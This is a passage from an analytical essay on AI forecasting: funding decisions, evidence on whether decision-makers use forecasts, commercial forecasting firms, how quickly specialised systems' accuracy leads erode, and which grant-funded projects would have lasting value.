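Neither the fund's page nor the earlier notice to applicants explains the decision, so it isn't clear whether Coefficient Giving agrees with the critics. The page says that it will keep making "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as the one for advanced AI. One commenter welcomed this, because forecasting projects would presumably have to compete with the other projects those funds could support. The essay's author expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million on forecasting in 2026 or 2027 anyway.

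The change may matter more for smaller groups. Gooen's Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute has stopped most of its work, and a comment under *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* says that two funders interested in its kind of project both closed fairly quickly. A group that needs years to win an agency's trust can't easily plan its work when its funders might close that soon.

### Experiments on people who receive forecasts

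Experiments could settle some of this, but most have tested whether AI help makes people better forecasters. In a 2024 study by Schoenegger, Tetlock and others, 991 people could consult a language model while answering forecasting questions. Those with either of two stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than a comparison group with a weaker model. One assistant was designed to give good advice and the other to be overconfident, so it isn't clear how much the quality of the advice mattered. The models are also long out of date. Today's systems would probably help more, though some people might now do better to accept the system's forecast unchanged.

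Researchers at the London School of Economics studied the use of forecasts more directly. Metaculus ran a tournament for the researchers, who gave a report of its forecasts to two groups of decision-makers. Both groups then made forecasts on related but different questions. This can show whether decision-makers learn from other people's forecasts, but not whether they would change a budget or a policy.

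The researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform knew of no randomised trial of forecasts' effect on real decisions and was working on one. If officials normally revise 20% of their draft recommendations and seeing an AI forecast raises this to 30%, a trial with about 290 recommendations with forecasts and 290 without would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large grant-making agency could supply that many in a year, but a foreign ministry deciding about wars could not. In either setting, somebody would still have to judge whether the revised recommendations were better.

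Social scientists may be the clearest example of people who routinely use forecasts. Before an experiment, they have to guess the size of the effect to decide how many participants to recruit. If the effect is half as large as they assumed, they need about four times as many. In the researcher's working paper, averaging several people's forecasts reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments removed about 60% of what was left, leaving roughly 16% of the original error. Forecasts fit into this decision more easily than into most government decisions, because the formula for sample size already includes the expected effect and the person who reads the forecast also chooses the sample size.

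### Which obstacles AI removes

The late arrival of forecasts is probably the easiest problem for AI to fix. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, about a competition run by the Swift Centre, describes officials who have 15 minutes to read a briefing paper and two days to decide what to recommend. A crowd of forecasters can't do much in two days, especially if someone first has to write the question and recruit them. An AI system can produce a forecast within minutes and update it the next morning.

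AI also helps officials get forecasts on more relevant questions, because they can ask about their own plans instead of choosing from a public list. But they may not know what to ask. Coefficient Giving's example is a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, which matters a great deal but gives most organisations no reason to act differently. Officials would often learn more from a forecast of what each option would achieve, but AI systems are still weak at those causal questions.

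AI can now easily supply a missing explanation, and officials can ask it follow-up questions that a crowd would never answer. Coefficient Giving's staff thought this was important because a good accuracy record often isn't enough to convince decision-makers. But explanations don't guarantee that decision-makers will use the forecasts. RAND's forecasters wrote 183,752 explanations, more than nine for every ten forecasts, and the programme still closed.

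According to the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, decision-makers say it is especially important to be able to give a forecasting system their private documents. An AI system could read these on an agency's own computers, whereas crowds on public websites can't see them. But the American intelligence market already ran on a classified network, and analysts ignored it. Of the 18 interviewees who gave an opinion, half wanted any future platform to be entirely unclassified, and only three wanted it to be entirely classified. So secrecy was probably not the main obstacle to analysts using the market, although it might be for a company that won't put its product plans on a public site.

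AI could do more to address the doubts about accuracy that nearly half the interviewees mentioned. At little cost, a department could have an AI system forecast several hundred short-range events in the department's field and compare the results with its staff's judgement within a few months. That comparison would be more convincing than a ranking based on other people's questions. It could also feel threatening, because it would create the kind of record that some mid-level officials seem to have feared.

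Decision-makers may ignore forecasts they don't like, and making forecasts cheaper does little to change that. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, quotes a historical account of George H. Butler, who set out in advance how a conflict could escalate. American policymakers took that path anyway, because events seemed for a while to favour the optimists. A leader who has publicly backed a project has similar reasons to ignore a forecast that it will fail, however good the forecast is.

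Cheap forecasts might even make this worse, because an adviser can ask a question in several slightly different wordings and report the most favourable answer. If a system's answers vary across wordings with a standard deviation of five percentage points, reporting the best of ten will overstate the plan's chances by nearly eight points on average. Doing this with a human panel would be slow, expensive and embarrassing. An organisation could prevent it by fixing the wording beforehand and keeping every answer. It could also decide in advance what probability would make it reconsider, which would at least make ignoring the forecast more awkward. But someone senior has to want these rules, so AI doesn't remove the need for a champion.

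### Publishing forecasts where chatbots will find them

Forecasters could also publish good forecasts openly instead of trying to win over each institution. Many officials, journalists and voters already ask chatbots about policy, and chatbots draw on public web pages. A minister who would never open a forecasting website might still see its estimate in a chatbot's answer.

Publishing forecasts has a few advantages over private advice. The publisher doesn't need to build a popular product or get through government purchasing rules. People may also come across forecasts they wouldn't have looked for, including ones that make their own plans look bad. A minister's opponents can also see a public forecast, which makes it harder to suppress. But nobody can charge much for information that everyone can read, so public forecasts probably need donors more than private ones do.

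Published forecasts would have to be very well documented to persuade anyone with a strong interest in disagreeing. They would also go out of date. Suppose that in January a system gives a 30% chance of a coup by the end of the year, with the same risk each month. If nothing has happened by the start of October, the chance of a coup in the rest of the year is about 8.5%. A chatbot that found the January page could still tell people 30%. AI systems can update thousands of pages cheaply, but the publisher can't make a chatbot read the latest version. People with an agenda could also flood the web with forecasts of their own.

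Delivering forecasts privately is better when the question depends on secret documents or when publishing the answer would change the outcome. For broad questions, such as how soon AI will automate research, publishing forecasts looks more promising and would be fairly easy to test. A publisher could write forecasts for 200 questions, release a random half and check a month later whether chatbots' answers had moved towards the published numbers. That would show whether the forecasts reached chatbots, though not whether anyone acted on what the chatbots said.

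### What people lose when they don't make the forecast

The economist Tim Harford has doubts about handing forecasting to machines. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) is impressed that specialised AI systems now match superforecasters on ForecastBench, but points out that both score only about 69 on its index, closer to the 50 for guesswork than to a perfect 100. That is a fair warning to anyone who expects near-perfect forecasts. However, a perfect score isn't possible when events are partly a matter of chance, and a forecast can improve a decision even when it is far from perfect.

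Harford also worries about who controls the systems, because predictions can be attempts to shape the future and some of the world's most powerful companies own the leading AI models. For example, a company could benefit from a low forecast of the risk from its own products. Public scoring would reveal a crude bias on ordinary questions, but it would take a very long time to reveal one on rare disasters.

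His most interesting objection is that the process of forecasting may be more valuable than the number it produces. He compares taking only the number to having a language model write an essay. The essay may be excellent, but the person who typed the prompt hasn't done the thinking. A good scenario-planning exercise gets experts and decision-makers to think through an uncertain situation together. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes have also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

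A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge reached a similar view in the *Forecasting is Way Overrated* discussion, after investigating a grant to set up a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone the grantmaker interviewed mainly valued having to write useful questions, break down their reasoning and find out exactly where they disagreed, and treated good forecasts as a side effect. The grantmaker, who is also a superforecaster, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% and one of 65%. If that is right, further gains in accuracy would help such institutions little, and a system that delivers a finished number could remove the process the interviewees valued most.

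Taking part in forecasting doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will influence decisions. Thousands of people forecast on the American intelligence market, and they may have learned from it, but hardly any of their forecasts reached a finished report. Participation also takes time from people who have very little to spare. An organisation could get some of the benefits of both participation and AI forecasting by having its staff write down their own probabilities and reasons before they see the AI system's. They would still have to think the question through, and large disagreements with the AI forecast would show them which parts of their reasoning to re-examine. Comparing their answers before and after they saw the AI forecast would also show how often it changed their minds.

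## What deliberate effort adds to a commercial field

Companies now sell AI forecasts and trade on them, so forecasting systems will keep improving whether or not donors pay for them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expected outside effort to speed up obviously profitable or "in vogue" applications by only weeks or months, and forecasting was probably both by 2026. A grant's contribution therefore depends on what these companies are likely to leave undone.

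### The companies and how they make money

Four specialised firms stand out: FutureSearch, Mantic, Preseen and Cassi. Toby Shevlane, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mantic in London with Ben Day. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports that Mantic had raised $4 million, partly from the trading firm DRW. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent, says Mantic raised another $25 million in September 2026, after its system beat every human in the summer Metaculus Cup. If that figure is right, that round alone was at least two and a half times what Coefficient Giving had offered for AI forecasting and AI reasoning together.

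Cassi is much smaller. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025) advised it on a £500,000 funding round with backers from defence and capital markets, and describes Cassi's customers as "boards and commanders". FutureSearch sells forecasts to anyone with an account, while Preseen was still testing its product with a limited group in July 2026.

Some of these firms also trade. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays claims from two founders. One said Preseen's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The other said FutureSearch was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which is balanced so that a general rise or fall in share prices has little effect on it. Alexander believes both founders but gives no trading records, and founders whose systems lost money would have had less reason to talk about their results.

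Even if the Kalshi story is true, nobody could sustain that rate of return for long. Turning $35 into $2 million in seven months is a 57,000-fold gain, or nearly fivefold every month. Another seven months at that rate would produce over $110 billion. When Alexander asked whether the gain could be repeated, the founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

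This competition rewards accuracy without help from donors, since a slightly better forecaster takes money from a slightly worse one. It also affects which questions get attention. FutureSearch's *Find Profitable Prediction Market Trades* describes a trading method that starts with a quick AI check, which costs about a cent per market. The check drops sports and cryptocurrency, where specialised traders have an advantage, and keeps subjects like elections, geopolitics, policy and economics. The method then compares forecasts with live prices and ranks the questions by expected profit. A question about AI regulation would rank highly if its price looked wrong, whether or not the regulation was important.

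Large AI companies have become interested too. xAI and Google DeepMind have entered ForecastBench, and Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists "epistemics" among the capabilities of a general-purpose model. Alexander thinks the small firms' "moats are pretty small", so the large companies could copy what they do.

### How long a specialised lead lasts

Metaculus has the most useful estimate of how much specialised work improves forecasts. In its fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points more per question, on a logarithmic scale, than the same kind of model without one. If the plain model gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, a bot would score 5 points more by giving it about 63%, and 11 points more by giving it about 67%.

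General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would need 5.6 months to make up 5 points and 12.2 months to make up 11. The midpoint of 8 points would take 8.9 months, which is why Metaculus says good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

The true figure could be lower, because Metaculus picked the top five after seeing the results and some of their lead was presumably luck. But several people in the field told Alexander that nine months was too low. In July 2026, Alexander put ordinary chatbots 9 to 12 months behind the best specialised systems. By November, he put them about six months behind and expected general models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. Both are rough judgements, so the gap may not have halved in four months, but none of these estimates is much longer than a year.

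Suppose a funder pays for a free forecasting system that is 8 points better than today's chatbots. If the system were ready immediately, its lead would shrink steadily and disappear after about nine months. If it took six months to build, chatbots would have gained 5.4 points by then, and the remaining lead of 2.6 points would last less than three months. The total benefit, measured by adding up the lead over time, would be about a tenth of the benefit of having the system today. Alexander estimates that ordinary chatbots are six months behind the best specialised system. If so, a six-month project to match today's best system would finish just as ordinary chatbots caught up.

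The calculation assumes that the developers never upgrade their system, but they could put each new model into the same scaffold and perhaps keep their lead. The falling rankings of Metaculus' own simple bots suggest that the best scaffolds still add something. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* also concluded that scaffolds matter much more once everyone is using the best models. However, the funder would have to keep paying for upgrades, and Mantic and Preseen would be making similar ones anyway. The grant therefore contributes only the funded system's lead over those firms' systems, which could easily be zero.

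Good scaffolds aren't very hard to build, either. Among the 39 developers in the survey, time spent had almost no correlation with score (0.08). Some of the ten best bots took less than 40 hours to build, and others took more than four months of full-time work. Some kinds of scaffolding may stay useful longer than others. After the spring 2026 tournament, *What AI forecasting strategy works best* advised developers to work more on research features, such as reading web pages reliably, than on reasoning features. That fits the idea that newer models reason better on their own but still can't read a page that their software fails to load.

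Specialised training may now be more useful for reducing costs than for increasing accuracy. *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026), Mantic's guest post for Thinking Machines, describes training Inkling 2 Small to research questions and forecast the answers. On 200 numerical questions, the trained model was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at one-fifteenth of the cost per forecast. Inkling 2 Small is far from the strongest general model, so this doesn't show how the same training would affect a stronger one.

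A grant that improves only accuracy on standard questions mostly brings that improvement a few months earlier. That could still be worth a lot if a critical decision fell within those months, but a funder would rarely know this in advance.

### Which projects would last

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes two tests for work with lasting effects. The first is whether more computing power would solve the problem anyway, since general methods that use more computation tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge (AI researchers call this the "bitter lesson"). The second is whether industry already has strong reasons to do the work. He sees some value even in projects that fail, because the people who work on them learn skills they can apply to later models.

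The table applies these tests to six projects. Its judgements about industry are as of the end of 2026, and some would have been different when Finnveden wrote.

| Project | Would more computing power solve it? | Does industry have a strong reason to do it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy on standard questions | Mostly | Yes | Fails |
| Benchmarks for conditional and long-range questions | No | No | Passes |
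| Automatic question writing and resolution | Partly | Yes, for training | Mostly fails |
| Open forecasts on AI policy | No, but it makes them cheaper | Only as advertising | Passes |
| Tools that accept confidential documents | No | Yes, for clients who can pay | Mostly fails |
| Demonstrations for governments | No | Yes for sales pitches, no for neutral tests | Passes if independent |

Mantic's post shows why companies may not produce benchmarks. The company forecast 2027 revenue and earnings per share for each of the roughly 500 large American companies in the S&P 500. It did so under 50 scenarios, each time assuming that the scenario would happen and then that it wouldn't, which makes about 100,000 forecasts. At most one forecast in each pair can ever be scored, because the scenario will either happen or not. Even 50,000 scored forecasts would provide much less evidence than 50,000 independent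 ones, since one recession would affect thousands of them together.

Mantic can sell such forecasts without a public test of how well they capture a scenario's effects, and a test might show that a rival's were better. The Forecasting Research Institute is already working on a benchmark for conditional questions, so a new funder should first find out what that benchmark will leave out. Long-range questions are a likely gap. A forecast about 2036 can't be scored until then, however much computing power is available, and a firm that depends on trading profits has little use for a score that takes ten years.

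Models trained only on text from before a certain date would help here. Finnveden suggests training a model on text in date order, which could produce versions whose training data ends at different dates. Developers would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, and they are unlikely to risk it unless smaller trials show that the order doesn't make the model worse. A funder could pay for those trials. Such models are part of the data infrastructure that Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt recommended for Forethought in 2026.

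Industry has built part of this infrastructure for itself. Mantic stores news, economic data and a searchable copy of Wikipedia's whole revision history, 1.32 terabytes of text, so that its agents can read each page as it stood on a past date. Mantic estimates that one of its training runs would have taken about nine years with outside services, because they limit how fast users can request data. A shared archive would let universities and charities run backtests without pages whose later edits leak the answers. Companies have much less reason to share such an archive with competitors than to build one for themselves.

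In 2024, Finnveden named question writing as an example of a project that passed both tests, though he worried that the models weren't quite good enough yet.

Since then, industry has found that it needs the questions. Mantic counted about 848,000 numerical questions that resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026. Removing duplicates left 304,000. Removing questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices left 6,600, and removing low-quality questions, such as what someone would say or how many views a video would get, left 3,900. The company therefore used language models to write 45,000 more from the news. Training a model on them also improved its scores on questions from the public sites.

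A grant to build another general tool for writing forecasting questions would largely repeat existing commercial work. Funding may still be useful for public question sets on subjects that companies neglect. Mantic, for example, concentrates on quantities, such as how many ships remain in the Persian Gulf, while a funder might care more about whether regulators will enforce a new AI law.

**Open forecasts on AI policy.** More computing power makes forecasts on AI policy cheaper, but someone still has to choose the questions, publish the answers and record the mistakes. Companies already do a little of this. De Neufville links to public Preseen forecasts, including one about which plan in a report on AI's future will come closest to what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard covers catastrophic risks. A company has reason to publish enough forecasts to attract customers,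 but not to cover a subject thoroughly or keep updating a forecast that nobody is paying for.

The forecasts would be cheap. Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 for one, and at that price, updating 200 policy forecasts every week would cost about $83,000 a year. A cheaper system might reduce this a lot. Most of the budget would probably go to the people who write the questions and check the answers. Nobody seems to have measured how much of AI policy companies' public forecasts cover, so the claim that this project passes the industry test is an inference from what companies gain by publishing.

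**Confidential documents.** For an AI to read a ministry's secret files safely, it needs security work and legal agreements as well as computing power and a capable model. But customers with valuable secrets can usually pay to protect them. Firms seem to be pursuing this market, judging by Cassi's investors and intended customers, though Cassi's funding announcement doesn't state whether its product can handle secret material. A donor could do more for groups that companies may overlook, such as an opposition party, a small country's regulator or a parliament's research staff. With that help, these groups could act as checks on governments and AI companies.

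Finnveden would aim demonstrations at AI companies and governments, which will probably have the best models or make the most important decisions. As he argued, a demonstration can work even if its technology is soon obsolete, so a scaffold's short life matters less for demonstrations.

He also guesses that forecasting never became common among people because professions change slowly and good forecasting habits don't help enough for an outsider who has them to beat an experienced professional who doesn't. AI developers already measure their systems with numbers, and he expects AI to gain so many other advantages over human experts that institutions will have strong reasons to switch. This is plausible, but the US intelligence community's prediction market gave analysts accurate probabilities for years, and hardly any of them used it.

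Forecasting companies will readily demonstrate their products to a defence ministry, but they have less reason to run a neutral comparison with the ministry's staff or a free chatbot. A donor could pay for that comparison. Finnveden suspected that working with governments would involve a lot of friction and that developers should first improve their tools elsewhere, though he held this view weakly and would have deferred to people who knew governments better. The tools have improved a lot in the two years since, which weakens the case for waiting. De Neufville now thinks the real challenge may be working out how to use forecasts rather than making them accurate.

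### Whether other epistemic tools need the money more

Critics of putting forecasting first can accept all of this and still argue that the money should go elsewhere. Fact-checking and tools for philosophy have no equivalent of Kalshi, where better answers immediately earn more money, so a donor could probably speed them up by more. If the same grant could advance forecasting by one month or a fact-checker by twelve, funding forecasting would make sense only if getting it a month earlier were worth at least twelve times as much as getting the fact-checker a month earlier. Nobody has measured these speed-ups, but the assumed difference between them would have to be far off to reverse the conclusion.

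Automation may also make some of the other tools more urgent. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and subject knowledge, and Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt think responsible groups tend to have more of both. As AI takes over the development work, computing power will matter more, and irresponsible groups can buy that just as easily. That increases the risk that a misleading tracker wins people's trust before a good one does.

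The main argument for deliberate effort is that trading for profit doesn't produce public forecasts on policy. A trader makes money by knowing something that the market price doesn't yet reflect, so publishing the forecast before trading would give the profit away. Traders also need a market with enough money in it, and most policy questions don't have one. Mantic estimates that the major prediction markets cover only about 1,000 interesting global issues. The 3,900 questions it found usable were less than half a percent of the numerical questions that resolved in 2026. Mantic was choosing questions to train a model, so it didn't select them for public value, but its filter shows how much of the activity on these markets concerns sports, prices and trivia.

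Trading produces some public information. When an AI system buys a contract because an election outcome looks underpriced, the price rises and everyone can see it. Donors therefore have little reason to pay for forecasts on questions that already have busy markets. The case for donor funding is much stronger for a question such as whether a licensing rule would delay dangerous AI training, which has no busy market and might never resolve cleanly. But AI systems are least proven on questions like this, so a funder would have to pay for tests as well as forecasts.

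This reply supports public tests and public forecasts, which may be fairly cheap, but it doesn't justify spending a large budget on making forecasts more accurate. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers $175,000 a year in prizes, including $50,000 for each main tournament. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 111 bots from outside developers took part, so the main prize fund came to about $450 per bot. Those prizes and the 200 weekly forecasts would cost about $258,000 a year. Even if staff, question writers and human forecasters made the total ten times as high, a funder with $10 million a year would have almost three-quarters of it left for fact-checking and other tools that companies have less reason to build.
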